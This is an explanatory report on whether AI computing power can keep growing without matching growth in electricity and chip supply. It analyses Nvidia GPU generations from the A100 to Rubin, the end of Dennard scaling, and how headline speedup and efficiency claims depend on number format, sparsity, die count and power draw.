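# Hardware scaling limits: can AI computing power keep growing without matching growth in electricity and chip supply?

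## What determines how much computing power AI has

Computing power, or compute for short, is the rate at which chips can do arithmetic. AI developers use it to train models, run experiments and answer users' requests. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. It also estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the signs of this are not statistically significant.

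Forecasts of AI progress often extend this growth several years ahead, because more compute lets developers train bigger models and test more ideas. The growth has to come from chips that do more work per unit of energy, from more chips, or from more electricity to run them. So far, energy efficiency has not risen fast enough for compute to keep multiplying while chip factories and power stations grow slowly. Extending the compute trend therefore also means forecasting a great deal of construction. Among the leading AI supercomputers that Epoch AI catalogued in 2025, performance grew 2.5-fold a year while power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. If those trends continued, the largest machine of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts (GW), about the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

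### What an accelerator does and how to rate it

Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices) and adding up the products. A chip can calculate each entry of the result separately, so it helps to have thousands of simple arithmetic units working at once. A general-purpose processor has far fewer units, each more versatile. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia specialized its chips further for this arithmetic. In 2017 the company added "tensor cores", units that operate on whole small matrices. The first version could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one tick of the chip's clock.

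An AI chip does its arithmetic on a die, a single piece of silicon. Manufacturers make many dies at once on a circular wafer, typically 300 millimetres across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. The equipment that prints the circuits can expose only a limited area at a time, which limits the size of a die. Nvidia's dies came close to that limit, and with its 2024 Blackwell generation the company began joining more than one die into a single large GPU. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the dies, holds the model's numbers and feeds them to the arithmetic units. Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory into a package, which the buyer counts as one GPU. Epoch AI's breakdown of chip costs covers roughly the package and its circuit board. Networking, ordinary processors, cooling and power supply add to that cost, and they use electricity too.

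The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, as 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵, in FP16, a format that represents each number with 16 bits. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so the same chip manages about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip's speed is therefore hard to interpret without the number format. The gain from shorter numbers is a one-off, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left to go lower, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

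The standard measure of a chip's power use is thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most the chip can draw continuously. A recent accelerator has a TDP of around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Dividing a chip's speed by its power gives its energy efficiency in FLOP/s per watt, which is the same as operations per joule because a watt is a joule per second. TDP leaves out the power used by everything around the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, puts the draw of a whole data centre at about twice the combined TDP of its chips.

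All these ratings are theoretical peaks. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Better memory and faster links can therefore raise useful output without raising peak FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. FLOP/s remains the best single measure, but it can understate or overstate progress for particular uses.

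Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Liang (2026) used the same unit in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reporting that some sixty very large data centres, running or under construction in July 2026, total about 12 million H100-equivalents.

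### Two ways to count the same computing power

Installed compute is the total computing power of the AI chips in operation. There are two ways to write it:

Installed compute = number of chips × performance per chip

Installed compute = power reaching the chips × energy efficiency

These equations are true by definition. The power reaching the chips is the number of chips times the power each one draws, and efficiency is each chip's performance divided by that power. When the two are multiplied, the power per chip cancels, leaving the number of chips times the performance per chip, as in the first line.

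Suppose a company has one million accelerators, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 1,000 watts. The first identity gives a total of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The second gives the same total, because the chips draw 1 GW in all and each performs 2 × 10¹² operations per joule. (The whole site would need about 2 GW.) To triple its compute with the same kind of chip, the company needs three million chips and 3 GW to run them, and whichever is in shorter supply limits the total. If all the chips arrive but only 2 GW is available to run them, a million chips sit idle and compute stops at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If all the power arrives but the supplier can deliver only enough chips to bring the total to 1.5 million, half the power goes unused and compute stops at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

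A better chip can ease one limit on computing power, chip supply or electricity, without easing the other. A new chip that is twice as fast but draws twice the power doubles compute for a buyer who can get only a fixed number of chips. It adds nothing for a buyer with a fixed supply of electricity, because each joule still powers the same number of operations. A chip that runs at the old speed on half the power doubles compute for the second buyer and adds nothing for the first.

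The identities also provide a check on real estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put all AI chips sold to date at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing over 10 GW before the overheads of servers and buildings. That comes to about 670 watts per H100-equivalent, or 3 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, a plausible average for chips of that period. Doubling the power to cover overheads gives at least 20 GW. Epoch AI's separate estimate for AI data centres in late 2025 was "tens of gigawatts", comparable to the peak demand of New York State. However, the sales figures count chips delivered, some of which were not yet running.

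Growth rates multiply in the same way. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold in each year, so better hardware must have contributed a factor of about 1.3. The performance of the leading supercomputers grew 2.5-fold while their power doubled, which leaves a factor of 1.25 for better hardware. In both cases, most of the growth came from extra electricity.

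### When faster chips needed no extra power

For about three decades, chips got much faster with far less help from the power supply. The reason lies in how a transistor uses energy. A transistor is a switch: a voltage on its gate lets current flow through it. Each time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges the transistors and wires attached to it. How much charge they hold at a given voltage is their capacitance. The power that goes into switching, called dynamic power, follows a simple rule:

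dynamic power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Frequency is the number of clock ticks per second. If nothing else changes, doubling a chip's frequency doubles the power it uses, and halving its voltage cuts the power to a quarter.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor while keeping the electric field inside it constant. They divided every dimension and voltage by a factor κ, and multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. Capacitance depends on area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer. Area falls by a factor of κ² and thickness by a factor of κ, so capacitance falls by a factor of κ. Current also falls by a factor of κ, and the circuit switches κ times faster.

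In the rule for dynamic power, capacitance contributes a factor of 1/κ, voltage squared 1/κ² and frequency κ, so each circuit uses 1/κ² as much power as before. Because κ² times as many of the smaller circuits fit into the same area, power per unit of area does not change, a result known as Dennard scaling. The team tested it with κ = 5, shrinking the insulator from 1,000 to 200 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). After they scaled voltage and current by five, the small transistor's measured current-voltage curves matched the large one's.

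Each new manufacturing generation typically shrank transistor dimensions by a factor of about 1.4. Under Dennard's rules, this fit twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, into the same area using the same power, so shrinking alone gave 2.8 times as much switching per joule.

Chipmakers never exactly followed Dennard scaling, which called for lowering voltage in step with transistor size. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reviews microprocessors from the mid-1980s to 2005. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then began to lower it as transistors shrank. Designers also roughly doubled clock frequency each generation, which was faster than smaller transistors alone allowed. Power density rose about thirtyfold over the period. Even so, Dennard scaling let designers make chips much faster with a much smaller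 increase in power.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard scaling depends on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrink, but transistors do not switch off completely. A transistor turns on at a gate voltage called the threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, and this leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops further. The rate of this fall depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size, so a smaller transistor with a lower threshold leaks much more when it is off. Dennard's team identified this in 1974 as the one part of the transistor's behaviour that did not scale, but leakage was then so small that most designers could ignore it.

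Thirty years of shrinking transistors used up that margin. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) report in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that, at high operating temperature, a change of about 100 millivolts in the threshold voltage changes leakage tenfold, so lowering the threshold by 200 millivolts raises leakage about a hundredfold. In the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of total power. Lowering both the supply and threshold voltages further would have raised total power for the same performance. Lowering only the supply voltage would have slowed the transistors, because their speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

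So the supply voltage stopped falling quickly. Horowitz and colleagues date the slowdown to the 130-nanometre generation, or one generation earlier for the fastest processors, while Dennard's own account puts the turning point at 90 nanometres. By the mid-2000s the rapid decline was over, having taken the supply from 5 volts to about 1 in roughly a decade. In 2023, Ho and colleagues still used 0.65 volts in their calculation for a modern transistor.

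The same shrink has very different results if voltage stays fixed. The comparison below assumes that wires shrink along with transistors and that speed still rises with κ.

| Effect of shrinking by a factor κ | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 1/κ |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 1 |
| Frequency | κ | κ |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 1 |
| Circuits per unit of area | κ² | κ² |
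| Power per unit of area | 1 | κ² |
| Energy per operation | 1/κ³ | 1/κ |

Shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 now doubles the heat from each square millimetre and gives 1.4 times as many operations per joule, compared with 2.8 times in the past. Cooling cannot keep up with a doubling every generation, so designers largely gave up on raising clock frequency and used the extra transistors to add more units working in parallel. Two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and they use less energy because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected that two generations of shrinking could still fit four times as many processors on a chip, each 32% faster, with no increase in total power. This would be a 5.3-fold gain, compared with eightfold under the old rules, and the projection assumed that engineers could solve several manufacturing problems.

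The approach pays off only if the work can be split into many parts, and matrix multiplication splits extremely well. The accelerator is in this sense a response to the voltage problem, but it does not solve it. Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that GPU gains have generally come with higher energy use and higher prices, unlike the gains of ordinary processors in the late twentieth century. Nvidia's B300 draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as the top server processors of 2025.

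### Moore's law, Koomey's law and growth rates

People often confuse Dennard scaling with two other trends. One is Moore's law, which concerns the number of components on a chip, not speed or power. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components per chip at which each component cost least was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) point out in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that Moore never stated the popular version of his law, that computing performance doubles every 18 months.

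Koomey's law describes the growth in computing's energy efficiency. Koomey and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour, at full load, doubled every 1.57 years from the vacuum-tube ENIAC of 1946 to the machines of 2009. While Dennard scaling held, transistor counts and efficiency rose together because shrinking transistors improved both, but the two trends then diverged. Koomey's later analysis, *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, found that efficiency doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000 and linked the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that supercomputer efficiency doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, while performance doubled every 1.85 years. A machine that kept pace with both trends would need about 7% more power each year.

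Comparing such figures requires converting between doubling times and annual growth. A quantity that multiplies by g each year doubles every ln 2 / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. New AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, so it doubles every 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. Conversely, a quantity that doubles every T years multiplies by 2^(1/T) each year.

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives two inconsistent figures for the efficiency of leading chips: growth of roughly 40% a year and a doubling time of about 2.7 years. Growth of 40% a year would double efficiency in 2.1 years, while a 2.7-year doubling time means growth of only 29% a year. According to the same overview, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which works out to 32% a year, closer to the slower rate. At 30% a year, an owner with a fixed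 supply of power could double its compute about every 2.6 years, but only by replacing every old chip as soon as a better one came out.

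## How to measure the speedup of a GPU generation

Nvidia released the B200 GPU in 2024 and its successor, the B300, in 2025. The B300 is as fast as the B200 in FP16 and 1.5 times as fast in FP4, according to Nvidia's specifications for eight-GPU servers. It is about 30 times slower in FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use for precise simulations, probably because Nvidia reassigned transistors from FP64 to shorter formats.

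All three comparisons are correct. The measured speedup of a new generation depends on which number format a forecaster chooses and whether they count operations that the chip skips. It also depends on whether they compare dies or packages, use rated or achieved speed, and follow the best chip of each year or every chip on sale.

### The choices behind a speedup

Comparing an old chip's speed in FP16 with a new chip's speed in FP8 roughly doubles the apparent progress. Developers do get this speedup if their models work equally well with shorter numbers. Nvidia reports that its 4-bit format, NVFP4, often comes within about 1% of the accuracy of FP8. But the gain is a one-off, so extrapolating a trend that includes it will overstate future progress. Comparing both chips in the same format avoids this error.

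The choice of format still matters, because Nvidia no longer speeds up all formats equally. By Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin GPU, from its 2026 generation, is 1.6 times as fast as a B200 in FP16 but 3.5 times as fast in FP8 and FP4. In *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain that Nvidia doubled the width of its tensor cores only for the shorter formats, because it expects most AI work to move to them. Del Sozzo and colleagues, whose data end in 2025, assumed that one could infer the trends for shorter formats from the FP16 trend, an assumption that does not hold for Rubin.

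Sparse arithmetic can double a chip's rated speed without the chip doing any more work. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Developers usually have to force half the values to zero to get this pattern, which reduces accuracy, and Chu and colleagues report that few have done so. Nvidia has often quoted sparse speeds. Its specifications list a total of 36 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16 for eight B200s, or 4.5 × 10¹⁵ each. The dense speed, at which the chip performs every operation, is half that.

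Nvidia advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP4 for Rubin, five times the dense speed of a B200. New circuits in Rubin detect and skip zeros as the chip runs, and the chip gets close to the advertised speed only if there are enough zeros to skip. Its dense speed is 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the like-for-like gain over the B200 is 3.5-fold.

The speedup also depends heavily on whether it is measured per package or per die. The B200 package contains two dies and is 2.5 times as fast in FP16 as the single-die H100, so each of its dies is only about 1.3 times as fast. Nvidia has counted both ways. In 2025 it called its planned Rubin rack NVL144, after its 144 dies, and then renamed it NVL72, after its 72 packages.

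All these speeds are peaks, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that chips reach between 20% and 70% of peak speed in AI training. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates rated speed at a boosted clock frequency, which the chip cannot hold for long without exceeding its TDP. Dividing rated speed by TDP therefore overstates the energy efficiency the chip can sustain. Growth rates are still usable as long as the overstatement stays about the same from one generation to the next.

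### Nvidia's GPUs from 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. To each measure they fitted a curve of steady exponential growth:

Y = α e^(βt)

Here t is the year, and α and β are constants. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, and the annual growth rate is e^β − 1. The team used peak speeds and treated each package as one GPU. If a chip had tensor cores for a format, they used the tensor-core speed. They fitted the curve to all 102 GPUs, and again to the best GPU of each year, chosen by average speed in FP16, FP32 and FP64. The results below are for dense arithmetic.

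| Annual growth, 2007–2025 | Best GPU of each year | All GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| TDP | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| FP16 speed per watt | 55.4% | about 55% |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 22.6% |

The growth factor for speed per watt is the growth factor for speed divided by the one for power, both shown in the two rows above it. For the best GPUs, 1.687 / 1.086 = 1.553, which matches the published 55.4% apart from rounding. For all GPUs, 1.623 / 1.046 = 1.552. At these rates, FP16 speed doubles every 1.3 to 1.4 years and speed per watt every 1.6 years.

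The choice of sample affects the results for power much more than those for speed. A standard expansion card can take only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs have a TDP between 200 and 300 watts, which lowers the overall average. The fitted trend explains only 16% of the variation in TDP in the full sample, compared with 73% among the best GPUs. The large chips used in AI data centres are near the top of the range, so the figures for the best GPUs are the better guide.

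Including GPUs from other companies makes little difference. AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's in FP16 and had 1.27 times the TDP.

### Why Epoch AI finds slower growth

Epoch AI's 2023 study found that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years (35% growth a year) and their energy efficiency every three years (26% a year). A later estimate of efficiency growth, in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), is higher but well below 55%.

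Part of the gap comes from the choice of chips. The 2023 study used 47 accelerators from several makers. Epoch AI's current database covers more than 180, including TPUs from Google and GPUs that researchers used to train notable models. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such a broad sample gives too much weight to chips that few people use.

The treatment of tensor cores probably matters more. Epoch AI's 2.3-year figure is for FP32 arithmetic on a chip's ordinary units. The study treated tensor cores and shorter formats separately, and found that FP16 on tensor cores was on average about eight times as fast as ordinary FP32 on the same chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined all of these in a single series. For the years before 2016 they used FP32 speeds, because Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no FP16 hardware and could only emulate the format at FP32 speed. Nvidia added FP16 hardware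 in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised speed roughly tenfold.

If the data are evenly spaced, a jump halfway through the series raises the slope of the fitted line by 1.5 times the natural logarithm of the jump, divided by the length of the series. For a tenfold jump in an 18-year series, that is 1.5 × ln 10 / 18, or 0.19. The slope for FP16 speed is ln 1.687, or 0.52. Subtracting 0.19 leaves 0.33, or growth of about 39% a year. This rough calculation brings the two estimates within a few percentage points of each other.

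Leaving out tensor cores altogether and including every kind of GPU lowers the estimate further. The economists Martin Baily, David Byrne and colleagues did both, and their data gave growth of 23% a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

The jump in speed from tensor cores belongs in a history of how much faster AI chips became, since AI developers use tensor cores for nearly all their arithmetic. It is safer to leave the jump out of a forecast, because Nvidia cannot introduce tensor cores a second time. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the growth they measured will continue at the same rate, because many of the improvements behind it may soon bring diminishing returns.

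### Huang's law

A much faster trend is called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the version Huang presented in 2024, the AI computing power of a single GPU had risen 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP16 on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

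Much of this growth disappears in a like-for-like comparison. The B200's speed halves to 10,000 × 10¹² operations per second with dense arithmetic, then falls to a quarter of that, 2,500 × 10¹², with 16-bit numbers instead of 4-bit ones. The ratio of 1,053 between the two chips therefore combines a factor of 2 from sparsity, a factor of 4 from shorter numbers and a factor of about 132 from everything else, including the introduction of tensor cores and the second die. A 132-fold gain in eight years is 84% a year.

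Extending Huang's law for another eight years would require new sources for all these gains. Going from 16 bits to 4 doubled speed twice, and halving the bits twice more would leave one bit per number. The speedup from sparsity could be gained only once, and most users never got it.

### From the A100 to Rubin

An 18-year average can also hide recent changes. The next table compares Nvidia's leading GPUs since 2020, using dense speeds for the whole package. The A100's figures come from Nvidia's data sheet. For the B200 and B300, the table uses the versions in Nvidia's large racks, which are slightly faster than the versions in its eight-chip servers. Their FP16 speeds are half their FP8 speeds, the same ratio as in the servers. For Rubin's power, the table gives the two standard settings that Chu and colleagues report.

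| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FP16 speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit speed (10¹⁵ per second) | 0.62 | 2.0 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| FP4 speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | – | – | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800 or 2,300 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
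| FP16 operations per joule (10¹²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| 8-bit operations per joule (10¹²) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 7.6 to 9.7 |

The A100's 8-bit speed is for whole numbers, since it has no FP8 hardware. The higher efficiency figures for Rubin assume that it reaches its full rated speed at 1,800 watts. That assumption is generous, because Chu and colleagues report that the 2,300-watt setting is somewhat faster, though the gain in speed is proportionally smaller than the increase in power.

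Since 2020, GPU power has risen much faster than its long-run average of 8.6% a year. TDP grew 6.8% a year from 2007 to 2020, from 171 watts to 400, and then 28% a year to a reported 1,800 watts in 2026. At the long-run rate, it would have reached only about 660 watts by 2026. Nvidia's planning figures suggest that operators will mostly run Rubin well below 2,300 watts. The company fits 40,000 of these GPUs into a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per GPU, which must also cover ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

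Some of this rise comes from putting more silicon into each package. Power per die slightly more than doubled, from 400 watts in the A100 to 900 in Rubin at its lower setting. Tom's Hardware's *Future AI processors said to consume up to 15,360 watts of power* gives 3,600 watts for Rubin Ultra, which is planned for 2027 with twice as many dies as Rubin, so power per die would stay at 900 watts. The 15,360 watts in the title is a forecast for 2035 by researchers at the Korean institute KAIST, and such chips would need new kinds of cooling.

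Because power has grown quickly, efficiency has grown far more slowly than speed. Between the A100 and Rubin, FP16 speed rose almost 13-fold, or 53% a year, close to the long-run trend. FP16 operations per joule rose only 2.2- to 2.8-fold, or 14% to 19% a year. Almost all of that gain came by 2024, and Rubin is at best 7% more efficient than the B200 in FP16. A forecaster who applied the long-run 55% a year to the A100 would have expected a 14-fold gain by 2026.

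The gains were larger at 8-bit precision. Speed rose 28-fold, and operations per joule rose 4.9- to 6.2-fold, or 30% to 36% a year. This efficiency growth rate is more relevant to estimates of installed compute in H100-equivalents, since that unit counts 8-bit speed, and it is close to Epoch AI's estimates. However, it depends heavily on Nvidia's decision to widen the tensor cores for short formats, and efficiency improved little at FP16, where Nvidia did not do so.

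### Why slow memory reduces the gain

A chip can do arithmetic only as fast as its memory supplies the numbers. Suppose a program performs a certain number of operations on each byte that it fetches. Its speed cannot exceed the lower of two limits:

peak speed of the chip

memory bandwidth × operations per byte

A program's compute and memory limits are equal when its operations per byte match the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. For an H100 in FP16, this is 989 TFLOP/s divided by 3.35 TB/s, or about 295 operations per byte. A program that performs fewer operations per byte leaves arithmetic units idle.

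Writing text for a single user takes far fewer operations per byte. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the chip fetches the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. It multiplies each weight by another number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations on a two-byte weight, or one per byte, so the H100 would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed. Serving 100 users together lets the chip use each weight 100 times, which raises the limit to about a third of peak. In practice the limit is lower, because the chip also has to fetch separate data for each user's conversation. Reading a long prompt uses more of the chip's peak speed, since the model can process many tokens at once. Chu and colleagues describe arithmetic as the main limit for reading prompts and bandwidth as the main limit for writing answers.

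This imbalance has worsened because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth, a problem engineers call the memory wall. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, Nvidia's best GPU of 2007 could perform 4.5 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. By 2025 the figure was about 290. Epoch AI found the same pattern among AI chips from several makers, with bandwidth doubling about every four years and computing speed every 2.3 years.

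Limited memory bandwidth can greatly reduce the speedup from a single GPU generation. The H100 has 3.2 times the peak FP16 speed of the A100 but only 1.6 times the bandwidth. A program that performs 100 operations per byte is limited by bandwidth on both chips, so it runs only 1.6 times as fast on the H100. The B300 has 1.5 times the FP4 speed of the B200 but the same bandwidth.

Rubin partly reverses the trend. Its bandwidth is 2.4 times that of the B200, a larger gain than in FP16 speed but a smaller one than in FP8. Nvidia advertised a bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second for Rubin in early 2025 and had raised the figure to 22 by the time it described the finished design. Chu and colleagues then reported that memory makers were struggling to reach this speed and predicted that the first chips would run closer to 20. Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2. Specifications for chips still a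 year or more away deserve caution because they may change too.

Shorter numbers help with bandwidth as well as arithmetic, because each one takes fewer bits. Moving from FP16 to FP8 doubles how many numbers the memory can deliver per second, but this gain is also a one-off.

### What claims of "50 times more per megawatt" measure

Nvidia claims far larger efficiency gains than any in the table. Its *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports that racks of B300s produce up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as systems of the H100's generation, and that Rubin's gain over the B200's generation is up to tenfold.

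The chips' arithmetic accounts for only a small part of this. From the H100 to the B300, FP8 operations per joule rose about 1.3-fold. The gain is about 3.8-fold when FP8 on the H100 is compared with FP4 on the B300. From the B200 to Rubin, FP4 operations per joule rose 1.8- to 2.3-fold.

Tokens per megawatt measures the output of a whole system running a particular model. One large improvement is the links between chips. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. These are spread over many GPUs, so the chips constantly exchange data. Nvidia's fastest links joined eight GPUs in its older servers and join 72 in its new racks. Cooling makes a smaller difference. Nvidia reports that sites with its B200 generation use 1.25 watts in total for each watt used by computing equipment, and that Rubin cuts this to 1.1, which leaves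 14% more power for computing.

Software also contributes to the speedup, and it can improve very quickly. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* describes an improvement of up to fivefold in one month on one model, DeepSeek V4, without a new chip.

The result also depends on how quickly each user gets an answer. Serving fewer users at once gives each of them a faster answer but produces fewer tokens per joule. An older system has a lower top speed, and near that speed it produces very few tokens per joule. A newer system can be many times more efficient there but have a much smaller lead at slower speeds. A claim of "up to" 50 times may describe only the speed at which the lead is largest.

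In the same article, Nvidia says the B300 rack's gain over the H100's generation varies by model, at up to 25-fold for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20-fold for GLM5.1 and 10-fold for Kimi K2.6. In its technical description of the B300, Nvidia also claims "50x higher AI factory output", but it gets that figure by multiplying a tenfold gain in answering speed by a fivefold gain in tokens per megawatt.

Nvidia's claimed gains in training are closer to the gains in arithmetic. The company projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as the B200's generation to train a model with ten trillion parameters in one month. Each Rubin GPU draws 1.5 to 1.9 times as much power, so training performance per watt improves by a factor of 2.1 to 2.7, only slightly more than the gain in FP4 operations per joule.

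Tokens per megawatt helps a company estimate how many customers a site can serve, but it is a poor measure of growth in computing power. Many forecasts of AI progress already include a separate term for better software, so multiplying that term by Nvidia's ratios would count some software improvements twice.

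## How to separate efficiency gains from added power and silicon

Nvidia's B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 when both use the same number format, but it draws 1.7 times the power and contains twice as many processor dies. To find how much of a speedup came from better technology, a forecaster can divide it by the increase in power and, separately, by the increase in silicon. The first result is the gain for a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity, and the second is the gain per wafer, which matters most when chip factories cannot keep up with demand.

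The original speedup should be divided by the increase in power and, separately, by the increase in silicon. Suppose a company puts two old dies into one package without improving either. Speed, power and silicon all double, so each division gives 1, meaning no efficiency gain. Dividing by power and then dividing the result by silicon would give one half, as if the technology had become worse.

A single equation links the quantities:

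speedup = increase in dies × increase in power per die × increase in operations per joule

From the H100 to the B200, this is 2 × 0.86 × 1.47 = 2.5.

### Three generations compared

The next table applies the method to dense 8-bit arithmetic. It uses the number of dies rather than their area because Nvidia makes these dies close to the maximum size that chipmaking equipment can print. The ranges for Rubin cover its two standard power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts.

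| | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Increase in power | 1.75 | 1.7 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Speedup divided by power | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Increase in dies | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Speedup divided by dies | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |

In FP16 the results for the H100 and B200 are the same, but dividing Rubin's 1.6-fold speedup by its increase in power gives only 0.8 to 1.1 times the performance per watt.

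The H100 has one die, like the A100, but draws 75% more power. Switching from the A100 to the H100 gave buyers 3.2 times as much computing power from the same number of chips, but 1.8 times as much from the same supply of electricity.

Most of the B200's speedup came from its second die, though each die draws 14% less power than an H100. The extra silicon may also account for part of the 1.5-fold gain in performance per joule, because two dies that share the work can each run at a lower voltage.

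Chu and colleagues attribute Rubin's speedup to three changes. The GPU has 224 blocks of arithmetic units instead of 160, or 1.4 times as many. Its tensor cores do twice as much FP8 and FP4 work per clock cycle, and the clock runs 1.25 times as fast. Together these give 1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5. Without the doubling from the tensor cores, the product is 1.75, slightly more than the 1.6-fold FP16 speedup in Nvidia's specifications.

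Counting dies understates Rubin's silicon because Nvidia moved the circuits that communicate with other chips onto small separate dies. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, estimated that this could free 20% to 30% of the main dies' area for computing. Treating the freed area as 20% to 30% more silicon lowers Rubin's gain per unit of area from 3.5 times to between 2.7 and 2.9 times. Rubin also has 60% more transistors than the B200, mainly because its 3-nanometre process packs them more tightly. Its FP16 speed is also 60% higher, so FP16 speed per transistor did not improve.

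Tom's Hardware relayed reports that Nvidia raised the Rubin GPU's power rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to keep it well ahead of AMD's MI455X. Analysts expected the AMD chip to draw about 1,700 watts.

Combining the three steps on a logarithmic scale counts every doubling equally. On this scale, extra power accounts for about half of the 28-fold speedup in 8-bit arithmetic from the A100 to Rubin, and for 59% to 69% of the 13-fold speedup in FP16.

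### Where the figures of 47% and 83% come from

gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) reports that computing power per watt rose about 47% from the H100's generation to the B200's, and nearly 83% from there to Rubin. It attributes both figures to a social media post by SemiAnalysis and specifies dense FP8, but gives no speeds or power ratings. The published specifications reproduce both numbers:

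H100 to B200: (5.0 / 1.98) / (1,200 / 700) = 1.47

B200 to Rubin: 3.5 / (2,300 / 1,200) = 1.83

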